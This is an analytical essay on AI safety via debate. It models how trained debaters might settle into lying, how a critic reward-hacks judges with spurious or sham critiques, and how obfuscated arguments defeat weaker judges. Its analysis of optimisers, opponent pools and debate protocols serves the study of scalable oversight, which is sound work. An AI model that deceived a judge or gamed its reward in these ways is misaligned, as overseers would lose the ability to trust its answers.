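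Flokas and colleagues cite a proof by Bailey and Piliouras that these rules move away from mixed equilibria in zero-sum games when they run in finite steps. In the lying game with a learning rate of 0.1, small circles around the equilibrium double in size about every ten turns. Noise can also move the players off the equilibrium in a single step. If Bob is at the equilibrium and learns from what each move would have earned in the latest debate, one lie from Alice raises his chance of checking from 50 to about 54.7 per cent, and one honest argument lowers it to about 49.8. Giannou and colleagues use jumps of this kind to prove that mixed equilibria are unstable, because a jump takes the players out of any smaller neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

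#### Mixed equilibria that debaters could learn

A different learning rule can settle at some mixed equilibria. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) identifies which ones from the matrix of couplings between the players. Each player's payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so its curvature in them is zero and the eigenvalues of this matrix sum to zero. If one eigenvalue has a negative real part, another must have a positive one, and some direction is unstable. Only equilibria with purely imaginary eigenvalues avoid this. So and Ma call an equilibrium uniformly stable if its eigenvalues stay imaginary however each player rescales its own updates.

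The lying game passes this test. Its coupling matrix is [[0, −2], [2, 0]] at every point, and if Alice and Bob divide their updates by positive numbers g and h, the eigenvalues become ±2i/√(gh). Work by So and Ma proves that players converge near such an equilibrium if, at each step, they move a small fraction of the way towards a smoothed best reply, which is the best reply under a penalty for playing too predictably. An entropy bonus in training works in a similar way. To get closer to the true equilibrium, the players need weaker smoothing and smaller steps, and the largest permitted step is roughly proportional to the square of the smoothing. The error after T steps therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T.

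So and Ma also prove that no joint change near a uniformly stable equilibrium benefits both players, ignoring the parts of each payoff that the player cannot influence. This rules out the kind of collusion that shared rewards can produce. But in the equilibrium that the debaters would learn, Alice still lies in one debate in twenty.

A harsher penalty for lying reduces this number, but not to zero. If Alice loses 4 points for a caught lie and Bob gains 4, the equilibrium has 2 per cent lying and 20 per cent checking. The judge has some freedom to set penalties. Irving and colleagues propose telling the judge to punish misleading conduct once the other debater has exposed it, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question. In a debate that ends only in a win or a loss, however, the liar can lose no more than the debate, so the penalty stays equal to the prize.

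### Many honest ways to argue

Real debaters have many honest ways to argue and many ways to check. If several do equally well, no single pair of them is a strict equilibrium, and the results on single points do not apply. Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023), in *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games*, extend those results to sets of strategies. They call a set closed under better replies if, whenever everyone plays inside it, any player who switches to a move outside it does worse. For learning rules like replicator dynamics, even with noise, they prove that a set formed by choosing some moves for each player attracts play as a whole if and only if it is closed in this sense.

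Suppose Alice can argue honestly either by giving a general proof or by working through an example, and Bob has a check suited to each. If his check fits her honest argument, he earns 0.15 and she loses 0.05. If it doesn't fit, they each earn 0.05. Either check catches a lie, and Alice then loses 1. Bob earns nothing if he doesn't check an honest argument. Alice does better when the check doesn't fit and Bob does better when it does, so they keep cycling among the four honest combinations. But as long as Bob uses one of the checks, lying leaves Alice at least 0.95 worse off than arguing honestly. Bob in turn does at least 0.05 worse if he doesn't check an honest argument. The set of honest combinations is therefore closed, and play that starts close to the set converges to it, though not to any single point in it. Boone and Mertikopoulos also estimate that with an entropy penalty, the probability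 of moves outside the set falls exponentially in the total size of the steps taken.

Debate safety needs only this weaker kind of stability, because a developer does not care which honest style the debaters use. But the condition is strict, because a reply that only ties counts as a better reply. In the lying game with k = 0, honesty and checking do not form a closed set, because not checking does just as well against honesty. Once not checking is in the set, lying becomes profitable and must be added too, so the smallest closed set is the whole game.

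A single exception can have the same effect in a larger game. Suppose Alice has a third honest style, an argument so simple that Bob gains nothing by checking it. If she used only that style, he could stop checking at no loss, and she would then gain by lying. Any closed set that contains the third style must therefore contain lying. For the set of honest strategies to be attracting, Bob must gain from checking every honest argument the debaters might settle on.

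### Paying for checks

The most direct remedy is to make k negative by rewarding Bob for checking even when he finds nothing, but the judge then has to recognise a real check. Suppose checking lowers Bob's payoff by 0.1 and the judge adds 0.2 for any critique that looks thorough. A real check of an honest argument now gives him 0.1, while a sham check gives him 0.2 because it skips the work. The difference between a real check and a sham is 2x − 0.1, the same as the difference between checking and not checking before the bonus. The bonus therefore gives Bob no more reason to look for lies, and when he stops looking, he now fakes his checks.

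Evidence from training suggests that this problem arises in practice. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and co-authors in which debate training raised answer accuracy while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) lists preventing such exploitation as an open problem in debate training.

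A critic can also weaken the judge's own checking. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic helped a weaker judge on code and logic tasks only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify rather than testimony to summarise. Three of the five pairings of models met both conditions. In the other two, the critic made no difference, and the share of cases in which the judge verified anything dropped by tens of percentage points once a critic had spoken. Although these experiments involved no training, they suggest that rewards for checking could fail most easily with the weak judges that debate is meant to help.

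The protocol of Kenton and colleagues removes one reason not to check, because Bob has no case of his own that needs the words. But if Alice's solution is correct, he earns something only when the judge errs. One of the two prompts they tried tells Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws, but confirming a correct solution earns him almost nothing. If Alice became almost always right, the reward would favour false accusations over both checking and silence.

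Bob has kept checking so far because his opponent still makes mistakes. In those runs, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 75 per cent, so Bob saw a wrong solution at least a quarter of the time. In the lying game, that error rate would make checking worthwhile at any cost below 0.5. Forgetting how to check is therefore a problem for debaters that have nearly mastered their questions. Practice on honest mistakes also may not preserve skill at catching lies, because a debater that slips in arithmetic has not arranged its argument to hide the error.

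### Planting lies

Instead of rewarding Bob for checking, a developer can make sure that some debates always contain a lie for him to find. Suppose the developer replaces Alice's argument with a prepared lie in a fraction p of Bob's debates, and Alice does not learn from those debates. If Alice herself is honest, checking earns Bob 2p − k more than not checking. With k = 0.1, any p above 5 per cent makes full honesty with full checking a strict equilibrium, and p = 10 per cent gives Bob the same incentive to check there as k = −0.1 would without the planted lies. The planted lies replace the 5 per cent that Alice must tell in the mixed equilibrium to make checking worthwhile for Bob.

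Some debate experiments have planted far more lies than that. Kenton and colleagues describe work by Radhakrishnan (2023) and by Arnesen and colleagues (2024) that trained debaters on reading questions with two possible answers and assigned them the wrong answer half the time. A debater assigned the wrong answer is rewarded for winning with it, so training improves its lying as well as its checking. Irving and colleagues see an advantage in their own design because it forces nobody to lie, so training does not explicitly reward deception.

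A developer can avoid training a model to deceive by taking the planted lies from a model that does not learn. But those lies then stop improving, and Bob learns to catch only the kinds they include. Suppose Alice can tell two kinds of lie that need separate checks, and each check lowers Bob's payoff by 0.1. If the planted lies are all of one kind, Bob's log odds of making the other check fall at a rate of 0.1, as they would with no planted lies. Lies of the other kind return once he checks for them less than half the time.

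Another way to keep disagreement in the training data is to select for it. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes a method that trains one model both to solve problems and to critique solutions. The model produces several answers to each problem, and a checker marks them right or wrong. The method discards problems on which all the answers earn the same reward, so the critique training always has both right and wrong answers to work on. The wrong answers come from the current model, so they become harder to spot as it improves, and training doesn't have to reward the model for producing them.

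Keeping only the problems on which a model's answers disagree means trying more problems as the model improves. Suppose the model answers each problem eight times and its errors are independent. If it is wrong 5 per cent of the time, about a third of the problems produce a disagreement. If it is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, fewer than one in a hundred do, and the developer has to try about 125 problems to keep one. The method also relies on known correct answers, which are not available for the questions that debate is meant for. A developer could look for disagreement without knowing which answer is right, but would miss every problem on which the model makes the same mistake each time.

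### Playing against past versions

The usual remedy for forgetting in self-play is to train against a pool of past opponents. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, played 80 per cent of its training games against its latest version and 20 per cent against earlier ones. This was meant to avoid "strategy collapse", in which an agent needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to handle the rest. Self-play is still notorious for overfitting to one opponent and forgetting how to beat past versions, according to *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

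Experiments in games support training against a pool of past opponents. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), researchers trained simulated sumo wrestlers against opponents drawn from different windows of past versions. Wrestlers that met only the latest opponent did worst. The best window depended on the wrestler's body. The paper suggests this is because an untrained four-legged wrestler is still a useful opponent in a small arena, whereas an untrained humanoid cannot stand up and loses within a few steps.

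Irving and colleagues say the remedy is not guaranteed to work and is not always necessary. The first version of AlphaGo used a pool of opponents, but later versions did not. Debate differs from Go, though, because a strong Go player meets threats in every game and so keeps practising its defence, while an honest debater never gives its opponent a lie to catch.

In the lying game, suppose one fifth of Bob's debates are against a pool of past versions of Alice that lied at an average rate of r. When the current Alice is honest, checking earns Bob 0.4r − k more than not checking. With k = 0, any past lying pushes his checking up, so the pool removes the drift. With k = 0.1, the pool helps only while r is above 25 per cent. If the first 100 saved versions lied half the time, all later ones are honest, and the pool chooses evenly among them, r falls to 25 per cent once the pool holds 200 versions,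 so the pool only delays the fading of Bob's checking.

Training against a pool of past opponents can even make play less stable near the mixed equilibrium. The pool cannot move the equilibrium, because past and present opponents behave alike once play has settled, but it delays each player's response. Bob keeps checking for lies after Alice has stopped telling them, and Alice stays cautious and honest after Bob has stopped checking. Suppose both players spend a fifth of their debates against past versions of their opponent that are on average 10 time units old, with older versions exponentially rarer. Small cycles around the equilibrium, which would otherwise stay the same size, then double in size in about 41 time units.

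Pools work better when they favour opponents that can still beat the current agent. OpenAI Five gave each past version a score that set how often it was chosen, and lowered the score whenever the current version beat it. The later football system in *TiZero* (2023) also started with an 80/20 mix. Once the agent won 80 per cent of its games, it sampled from the whole pool and favoured the opponents it was least likely to beat. The drone paper explains that such rules help because an agent that meets its past versions in proportion to how often they occurred wastes time on opponents too weak or too strong to learn from.

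In debate, such a rule would bring back old lying versions of Alice as soon as Bob stopped catching them. Suppose that Bob checks with probability q, that one fifth of his debates are against old versions, that a share 1 − q of these are liars, and that k = 0.1. When the current Alice is honest, checking gains him 0.4(1 − q) − 0.1, which is positive when he checks less than 75 per cent of the time and negative when he checks more. Full honesty with 75 per cent checking therefore attracts nearby play, because lying loses Alice 0.5 there and Bob's checking returns to 75 per cent after a push in either direction. The result that only strict equilibria attract does not apply here, because it concerns fixed games, in which a player's payoff is linear in its own probabilities. The sampling rule makes the debates Bob faces depend on how often he checks, which gives his payoff the own curvature that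 the original game lacks.

The football system TiZero adds a new opponent to its pool when the agent's average win rate over the whole pool passes 80 per cent. This threshold would need to change for debate, because an honest debater beats an equally honest copy of itself only about half the time and so would never reach 80 per cent against a pool filled with honest versions of itself. A debate pool would need to track the debater's success against lies separately.

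The debate pool would also need to keep the versions of the debaters that lied. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) describes Digital Red Queen, in which language models write small programs that compete to survive in a computer's memory, and each new program has to face all the earlier winners. A debate pool could similarly store every version that ever deceived the judge. But those versions would be weaker than the current debaters, so as the debaters grow more capable, Bob could beat every liar in the pool and still miss the lies that the current Alice would be able to tell.

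## What the training algorithm changes

Most of the analysis so far has assumed that two separate networks learn at the same speed, in very small steps, with no extra terms in their rewards. Real training departs from all of these assumptions. Even with the judge and the rules unchanged, a different optimiser can turn an honest equilibrium that attracts nearby play into one that repels it.

### Steps that are too large

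Near an equilibrium, each step of gradient play with step size γ multiplies the part of a displacement that belongs to an eigenvalue λ of the game Jacobian by 1 − γλ. That part shrinks if the factor has an absolute value below 1. Since

|1 − γλ|² = 1 − 2γ·Re(λ) + γ²|λ|²,

this happens exactly when γ < 2·Re(λ)/|λ|². The smallest of these bounds over all eigenvalues limits the whole system. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, use this condition to prove local convergence in zero-sum games. In a large network, a single pair of eigenvalues can therefore set the limit for every weight.

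In the invented game where Alice may overstate her case and Bob may object too much, the eigenvalues are 0.1 ± i, so the bound on the step size is 0.2/1.01, or about 0.198. Honest play is a strict equilibrium, yet steps of 0.5 drive the debaters away from it. If a disturbance pushes Alice to 1 and leaves Bob at 0, one step of 0.5 moves Alice back only to 0.95 through the judge's penalty, while her overstatement moves Bob to 0.5. Their distance from honest play rises from 1 to about 1.07 and keeps growing by about 7 per cent a step. This happens because Bob's new objections don't affect Alice until the next step, whereas with tiny steps they would start pushing her back while he was still moving.

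A lone learner can safely take larger steps when its loss is flatter. With a curvature of 0.1, it can take steps of up to 20. In the debate game, flatter losses require smaller steps. Reducing both own curvatures from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the largest safe step from 0.198 to 0.02. Even with the best step size, the time a departure from equilibrium takes to halve rises from about 139 steps to about 13,900. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, derive the same bound and note that, for eigenvalues with a given real part, the safe step shrinks with the square of the ratio between the imaginary and real parts. When they trained a small generative adversarial network, most eigenvalues near the equilibrium lay very close to the imaginary axis, so the problem is not confined to games with two parameters.

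A developer can tell whether oscillations come from an excessive learning rate or an unstable equilibrium by lowering the learning rate γ. Per unit of training time (steps multiplied by γ), a small deviation from the equilibrium grows at a rate of roughly γ|λ|²/2 − Re(λ). Halving γ halves the first term and leaves the second unchanged. If the oscillations die out at a lower learning rate, the original rate was too high. If they keep growing at about the same rate per unit of training time, the equilibrium is unstable.

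The bound also affects the safety case of Buhl and colleagues, which relies on regular retraining during deployment. Many training runs end with a low learning rate, at which the debaters may settle. If the developer later retrains them at a higher learning rate, the same reward can drive them away from the point where they settled.

### Reacting to the opponent's next move

Several update rules reduce this problem by letting each debater react sooner to the other. In the simplest, Alice updates first, and Bob then updates against her new strategy. The extragradient method, familiar from the modified xy game, instead takes a trial step and uses the slopes there to update both debaters from their original positions. With Alice at 1, Bob at 0 and γ = 0.5, the trial point is (0.95, 0.5). Bob is already objecting there, so Alice's slope is 0.595 instead of 0.1. The real step takes Alice to about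 0.70 and Bob to 0.45, reducing their distance from honest play from 1 to 0.83.

The optimistic method gets a similar effect without a trial step. It uses twice the current slope minus the previous one, which equals the current slope plus its latest change and serves as a forecast of the next slope. Daskalakis and Panageas show that each eigenvalue λ of the game Jacobian gives the optimistic update two factors, the roots μ of μ² − (1 − 2γλ)μ − γλ = 0. The equilibrium is attracting if every root, across all eigenvalues, has absolute value below 1.

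The four rules give very different results at the same strict honest equilibrium. The figures below are calculated for the invented game with eigenvalues 0.1 ± i.

| Update rule | Largest step at which honest play attracts | Long-run change in a departure per step at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient play, both at once | 0.198 | grows 7% |
| Gradient play, taking turns | 1.82 | shrinks 5% |
| Extragradient | 1.16 | shrinks 17% |
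| Optimistic | 0.60 | shrinks 29% |

Azizian, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2019), in *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods for a Whole Spectrum*, analyse this game with a general own curvature ε and prove that each extragradient step multiplies a displacement along λ by 1 − γλ + γ²λ². When λ is nearly imaginary, the last term shrinks the displacement because λ² is close to a negative real number. The convergence rate therefore does not vanish as ε goes to zero. If ε is 0.001, gradient play takes about 1.4 million steps to halve a displacement even with its best step size, while the extragradient method takes about 23 steps with γ = 0.25.

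Azizian and colleagues also prove that extra trial steps help little. In the worst case, no rule of this kind that uses only the current position and a fixed number of gradient evaluations improves on the extragradient rate by more than a constant factor. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) likewise attributes the slow convergence of simultaneous updates to eigenvalues with large imaginary parts.

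In debate, each gradient requires a batch of debates and the judge's votes on them. The extragradient method therefore needs about twice as many debates per step as gradient play, while the optimistic method needs no more. The optimistic method doubles each new gradient estimate and subtracts one copy of it at the next step, so it amplifies noise only in the short run. Taking turns requires separate updates for the two roles, so it is not possible when one network learns from both roles in the same step.

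#### Momentum

Momentum works the other way. Many optimisers, including Adam, follow a running average of recent gradients. If the average keeps 90 per cent of its old value at each step, the gradients in it are about nine steps old on average, so each debater reacts to where its opponent used to be. In the invented game, this lowers the largest safe step for simultaneous updates from 0.198 to about 0.0105. (Adam also rescales each parameter's step, so its own limit would differ.)

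*Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2018) proposes the opposite correction, in which each update subtracts part of the previous one. With simultaneous updates, subtracting half raises the largest safe step in the invented game to about 0.83. Azizian and colleagues report that on games like the xy game, negative momentum with alternating updates nearly matches the extragradient convergence rate.

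The extra damping does not depend on whether the resting point is an equilibrium. Suppose the judge's bias changes the eigenvalues at some resting point to −0.1 ± i. At least one debater could then gain by moving alone, and gradient play leaves the point at every step size. The extragradient method with γ = 0.5 still returns to it, shrinking a departure by about 3 per cent per step. Like the optimistic method in the earlier examples, it can hold debaters at honest play that the judge no longer fully supports, or at a dishonest point. The debaters leave such a point if the developer later switches to ordinary gradient play.

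### Unequal learning speeds

A developer can also give one debater a higher learning rate, or more updates, than the other. This cannot stop a differential Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game from being attracting when steps are small, but it has a large effect on attraction at other resting points.

In the non-Nash example, Alice's false claim survives because she covers each weak spot before Bob learns to attack it. If Bob learns τ times as fast as Alice, his row of the game Jacobian is multiplied by τ, which gives [[2, 2], [−2τ, −τ]]. The eigenvalues sum to 2 − τ and their product is 2τ. Since the product is always positive, the point attracts when τ is below 2 and repels when it is above 2. At τ = 3, the eigenvalues are −0.5 ± 2.4i, and a small departure doubles about every 1.4 units of Alice's learning time. Bob can then learn the specific objection faster than Alice can shift her defence.

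Finite steps lower this threshold. If Alice's step size is 0.1, Bob needs to learn only 1.67 times as fast as Alice. At equal speeds, any step above 0.5 would also drive the debaters away from the false claim. But larger steps do not favour honesty in general. The bound at the honest equilibrium in the other game is only 0.198, so a step of 0.3 would make that equilibrium unstable while leaving the false claim stable.

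#### What a fast follower guarantees

Fiez and Ratliff prove a general version of this. Suppose that the first player in a zero-sum game learns slowly, the second learns τ times as fast, and certain matrices at a resting point are non-singular. Then the point is attracting for every τ above some finite threshold if and only if it is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium with the slow player leading. They also prove that any point that is not such an equilibrium but is attracting at equal speeds becomes repelling once τ passes some finite value.

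A differential Stackelberg equilibrium satisfies two curvature conditions. As before, A and C are the own-curvature matrices of the slow player (the leader) and the fast player (the follower), and B is the leader's coupling block. First, C must be positive definite, so that the follower is at a strict local best reply. Second, A + BC⁻¹Bᵀ, the leader's curvature once the follower has replied, must be positive definite. The leader's own curvature can therefore be negative if the follower's reply adds enough positive curvature to offset it.

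When τ is very large, the fast player has almost finished replying before the slow player moves. One group of eigenvalues then approaches the eigenvalues of A + BC⁻¹Bᵀ, and the other grows like τ times those of C. The eigenvalues in both groups have positive real parts exactly when the two conditions hold.

Such points are also known as strict local minimax points. Fiez and Ratliff credit Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan with showing that, as τ goes to infinity, these are exactly the points that attract. In the definition of a minimax point, the minimising player chooses first, and the maximising player then chooses the reply that raises the objective most, at least among nearby replies. A Nash equilibrium also requires the first player's choice to be a best reply to the second player's, so every differential Nash equilibrium is a strict local minimax point, but some minimax points are not Nash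 equilibria.

The false claim is a Stackelberg equilibrium if Bob leads but not if Alice does. If Alice leads, Bob is the follower, and his own curvature of −1 fails the first condition. If Bob leads, Alice's own curvature of 2 passes, and so does Bob's curvature after her reply, −1 + 2²/2 = 1. The false claim therefore attracts more reliably if Alice learns faster. Under the theorem, speeding up one debater removes the points at which that debater is not at a best reply, but it can leave points at which the other could gain by moving alone.

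Having Bob learn faster can also make honest play attract. In the game with the biased judge, Alice's own curvature at honest play is −0.05, Bob's is 0.1 and the coupling is 1, so honest play attracts only if Bob learns more than half as fast as Alice. If a worse bias lowers Alice's curvature to −0.2, honest play repels when the two learn at equal speeds. It attracts again once Bob learns more than twice as fast as Alice, because his objections then arrive quickly enough to stop her overstatement from growing. Honest play is a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice leading for both values of her curvature, but the best choice of leader depends on the rules of the debate.

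#### Choosing the ratio

Unequal learning speeds can also make convergence faster. In the game with eigenvalues 0.1 ± i, halving a deviation from equilibrium takes 139 steps when Alice and Bob learn equally fast and about 46 when Bob learns ten times as fast, using the best step size in each case. In a strongly coupled zero-sum game with four parameters, Chasnov and colleagues found that convergence was fastest when one player learned about 28 times as fast as the other.

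Finding the threshold in advance is impractical for language models. Fiez and Ratliff compute it exactly from the eigenvalues of a matrix whose size is the product of the players' parameter counts. If each debater had a million parameters, that matrix would have a trillion rows. They give only an upper estimate of the ratio at which a bad point starts to repel. A developer would have to raise the ratio and watch what happens.

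The fast player's eigenvalues grow with the ratio τ, so the slow player must eventually take smaller steps as τ increases. Fiez and Ratliff add that training tends to stall in practice when τ keeps growing, because the faster player settles too quickly and the slower one stops making progress. In debate, a critic that won nearly every time would leave Alice with almost the same reward whatever she wrote. The theorem also does not rule out cycles, which can exist away from any resting point.

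In experiments on image data, Fiez and Ratliff found that training the generator and discriminator at unequal speeds could improve generative adversarial networks, and that the best ratio of speeds depended on how strongly they regularised the discriminator. This suggests that the effect persists in large networks, but it does not show that the networks had been stuck at non-Nash attractors when the speeds were equal.

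### Entropy bonuses

In the lying-and-checking game with k = 0.1, the only equilibrium is mixed, and replicator dynamics circles it forever. A common addition to reinforcement learning, the entropy bonus, breaks the circle. It rewards a player for being unpredictable, with a weight w that sets the strength of the reward. The log odds of lying then change at the rate

(1 − 2q) − w·ln(x/(1 − x)),

where x is the probability that Alice lies and q the probability that Bob checks. Bob's log odds gain a matching term. The bonus pulls both log odds toward zero, so a patch of starting points, which would otherwise keep its area, now shrinks at a rate of 2w.

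With w = 0.1, the eigenvalues at the new resting point are 0.1 ± 0.256i. Play spirals inward, and each turn takes about 25 units of time and reduces a small departure by more than 90 per cent. The bonus also moves the resting point, so Alice lies in 7.6 per cent of debates instead of 5, and Bob checks 62.5 per cent of the time instead of 50. Lying becomes slightly attractive to Alice because it is her rare move, and Bob has to check more often to make up for it.

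| Entropy weight w | Lying at the resting point | Share of a small departure left after one turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 5.03% | about 75% |
| 0.1 | 7.6% | about 9% |

In this game, a small entropy weight w adds damping with little extra lying, because the damping grows in proportion to w while the extra lying grows roughly with w² when w is small. This slower growth in lying depends on Bob checking half the time at the original equilibrium, where entropy has no direct effect on his strategy.

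The entropy bonus does more harm when honest play is already a strict equilibrium. With k = −0.1, full honesty with full checking is an attractor even without the bonus, and an entropy weight of 0.1 moves the resting point to about 0.6 per cent lying and 75 per cent checking. A developer who wants a strict honest equilibrium should reduce the weight towards zero late in training, although this also removes the damping needed if the equilibrium turns out to be mixed.

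#### Moving the reference

Work on zero-sum games offers a way to keep the inward spiral and remove most of the bias. An entropy bonus pulls the players towards the even mixture, whereas Perolat and co-authors pull them towards a reference strategy. Once learning settles, they make the resulting strategies the new reference and repeat. In the lying game with a weight of 0.1 and an even mixture as the first reference, lying settles at 7.6 per cent in the first round and at 3.3, 3.9, 4.9 and 5.2 per cent in the next four, and it approaches 5 per cent as the rounds continue. Sokota and co-authors also add a pull towards a reference strategy to each update. With a fixed reference, play approaches a smoothed equilibrium like the one at 7.6 per cent. The smoothed best replies in the later work of So and Ma involve a similar trade-off between stability and accuracy.

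All these methods address circling, and none of them makes honesty an equilibrium when the payoffs do not.

The two-move result must be applied to language models with care, because an entropy bonus there normally rewards unpredictability in the next word. A debater could get most of the bonus by varying its phrasing, with little effect on how often it lies or checks. Another common choice, a penalty for straying from the pretrained model, pulls the debaters towards that model's existing mixture of honesty and checking.

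### One network in both roles

When one network plays both Alice and Bob, changing a single weight can alter both debaters. A differential Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is still attracting, because the terms that couple the debaters have opposite signs and cancel when the update adds the two roles' gradients.

Non-Nash attractors have no such protection, because their stability depends on the coupling that cancels. In the example with the false claim, if a single weight shifts both Alice's defence and Bob's criticism, and shifts Bob's criticism c times as far, the combined curvature is 2 − c². The point therefore repels if c is above about 1.41. A network with many weights can move the two roles separately and keeps more of the coupling. But if its behaviour as Bob changes more readily than its behaviour as Alice, the effect still resembles a higher learning rate for Bob.

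#### When the two roles' gradients cancel

Sharing weights also creates a new kind of resting point. Self-play stops when the two roles' gradients add up to zero, while a Nash equilibrium requires each gradient to be zero. In an invented example, a single weight w controls boldness. As Alice, the network does best at w = 0, where it claims no more than it can support. As Bob, it does best at w = 1, where it objects to every flaw it sees. Alice's loss is ½w_A² − ½(w_B − 1)² and Bob's is the negative of that, with w_A = w_B = w. The gradient is w from Alice's role and w − 1 from Bob's, so training settles at w = 0.5, where Alice overstates and Bob lets some flaws pass. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because either role could lower its loss by 0.125 by changing alone, but training quickly returns to it after a small perturbation.

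This cannot happen in a perfectly symmetric debate, where swapping the two debaters swaps their costs. When the network plays itself in such a debate, both roles produce the same gradient, so the two gradients add up to zero only if each is zero. The simplest debate game is nearly symmetric, since both debaters state answers and take turns, but one of them speaks first. The protocol of Kenton and colleagues is far from symmetric, because Alice solves the problem and Bob criticises her solution.

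A network that can tell its roles apart can escape the compromise. Suppose that, besides the shared weight, it has one weight that affects only Alice and another that affects only Bob. Training cannot stop until the gradient for each of these is zero, which in this example happens only at the equilibrium, where Alice's boldness is 0 and Bob's is 1. But the escape may be slow. If each role-specific weight has a tenth of the shared weight's effect on behaviour, the debaters approach the compromise at a rate of about 2 and then move apart at a rate of only 0.01. A run that stops before they move apart would appear to have converged.

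A developer can detect the problem by recording the two roles' gradients separately. At a compromise, the gradients stay large and opposed while their sum is close to zero, although if they are noisy the developer would have to average over many batches to see this. The developer can also change the relative weight of the two roles in the update. Doubling the weight on Bob's gradient moves the compromise from 0.5 to about 0.67 but does not move an equilibrium, because both gradients are zero there. The fixed-opponent check proposed by Buhl and colleagues would also work if the developer trains a copy of the network. With Bob frozen at 0.5, the copy playing Alice would move towards 0 and its reward would rise.

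## What different debate rules guarantee

Whether honest play is an equilibrium depends on the rules of the debate. Several protocols have proofs that honesty wins, but the proofs use different notions of equilibrium, which make different demands on training. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the institute's research agenda, includes the question of how robust alignment proposals are to a change of equilibrium concept.

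### When neither debater can find the flaw

In recursive debate, Alice answers a question and splits her argument into subclaims, and Bob picks the one he disputes. Alice splits that one in turn, and they continue until a claim is simple enough for the judge to check. If her answer is wrong, at least one subclaim at every level is wrong too, so a Bob who always finds a wrong one wins. The PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues can rely on such a Bob because it places no limit on the debaters' computing power.

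Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), had people debate physics questions before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know to be flawed, although neither knows where the flaw is. They call this an obfuscated argument. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has factored it, although a quick test shows that it is not prime. The dishonest debater denies this with two subclaims, that the number has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these is false, but anyone who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number.

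They also give a method for defending a false claim F on other topics. Alice picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. She can split both in the same way, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, one of which is false. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example would defeat debate in practice, since a judge might see that verifying a primality test is much easier than finding factors. But as far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones for every physics question they had studied.

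If Bob can only guess which of the 1,024 claims is false, Alice wins 99.9 per cent of debates in which she defends a wrong answer. Two honest debaters each win about half, so Alice gains by lying, and honest play is not a Nash equilibrium for these debaters. It would be one if Bob had unlimited computing power. Bob could object that there is probably a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest Bob can say the same about a long, correct argument, and the judge would see almost the same exchange in both cases.

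A result about local stability does not help here. Training might still keep debaters near honest play for a while if half-learned obfuscation is easy to refute. But a large enough disturbance could move Alice to the better strategy further away, as in the first invented game. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation arose in the human experiments without anyone planning it, which suggests to them that it is "a likely attractor state in some settings".

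One solution is to make Alice write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater wins with probability above one half, by a fixed margin, against any opponent, even one with unlimited computing power. The judge checks only a constant number of steps. The guarantee is very strong because the honest debater can use the same strategy against every opponent. But the debater must write every step in a form that a person could judge, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that the resulting argument can be far too long to write out even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

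### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to be uncertain in the right places. In the July 2026 version, a debate goes as follows.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice's opening reward is larger on average the more probability Bob gives to her answer.
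2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw from these probabilities gives each subclaim a provisional answer, and an agreed rule combines the answers into a verdict on the claim. If the verdict differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
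4. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round, together with Bob's probability for it.
5. In the last round, the human judge's ruling replaces the random draw.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The stakes grow by a factor ρ in each round, so the judge's ruling counts most.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again, his error falls to about 0.01. Alice gains only from errors whose direction she can predict, so she gains almost nothing by lying.

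The proof shows that for every Alice, a suitable Bob exists. It starts from an estimator that treats all combinations as equally likely and looks for a test, built from Alice's abilities, that can tell the estimates from the truth. It then moves the estimates in the direction the test indicates and repeats. The process must stop after a limited number of corrections, so the final estimator is not too complex. Nobody could run this procedure in practice, because every correction requires knowing the right answers, so the proof gives no method of training a good estimator. The bound on the estimator's size grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so the theorem is useful only when there are few subclaims.

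#### What argument stability requires

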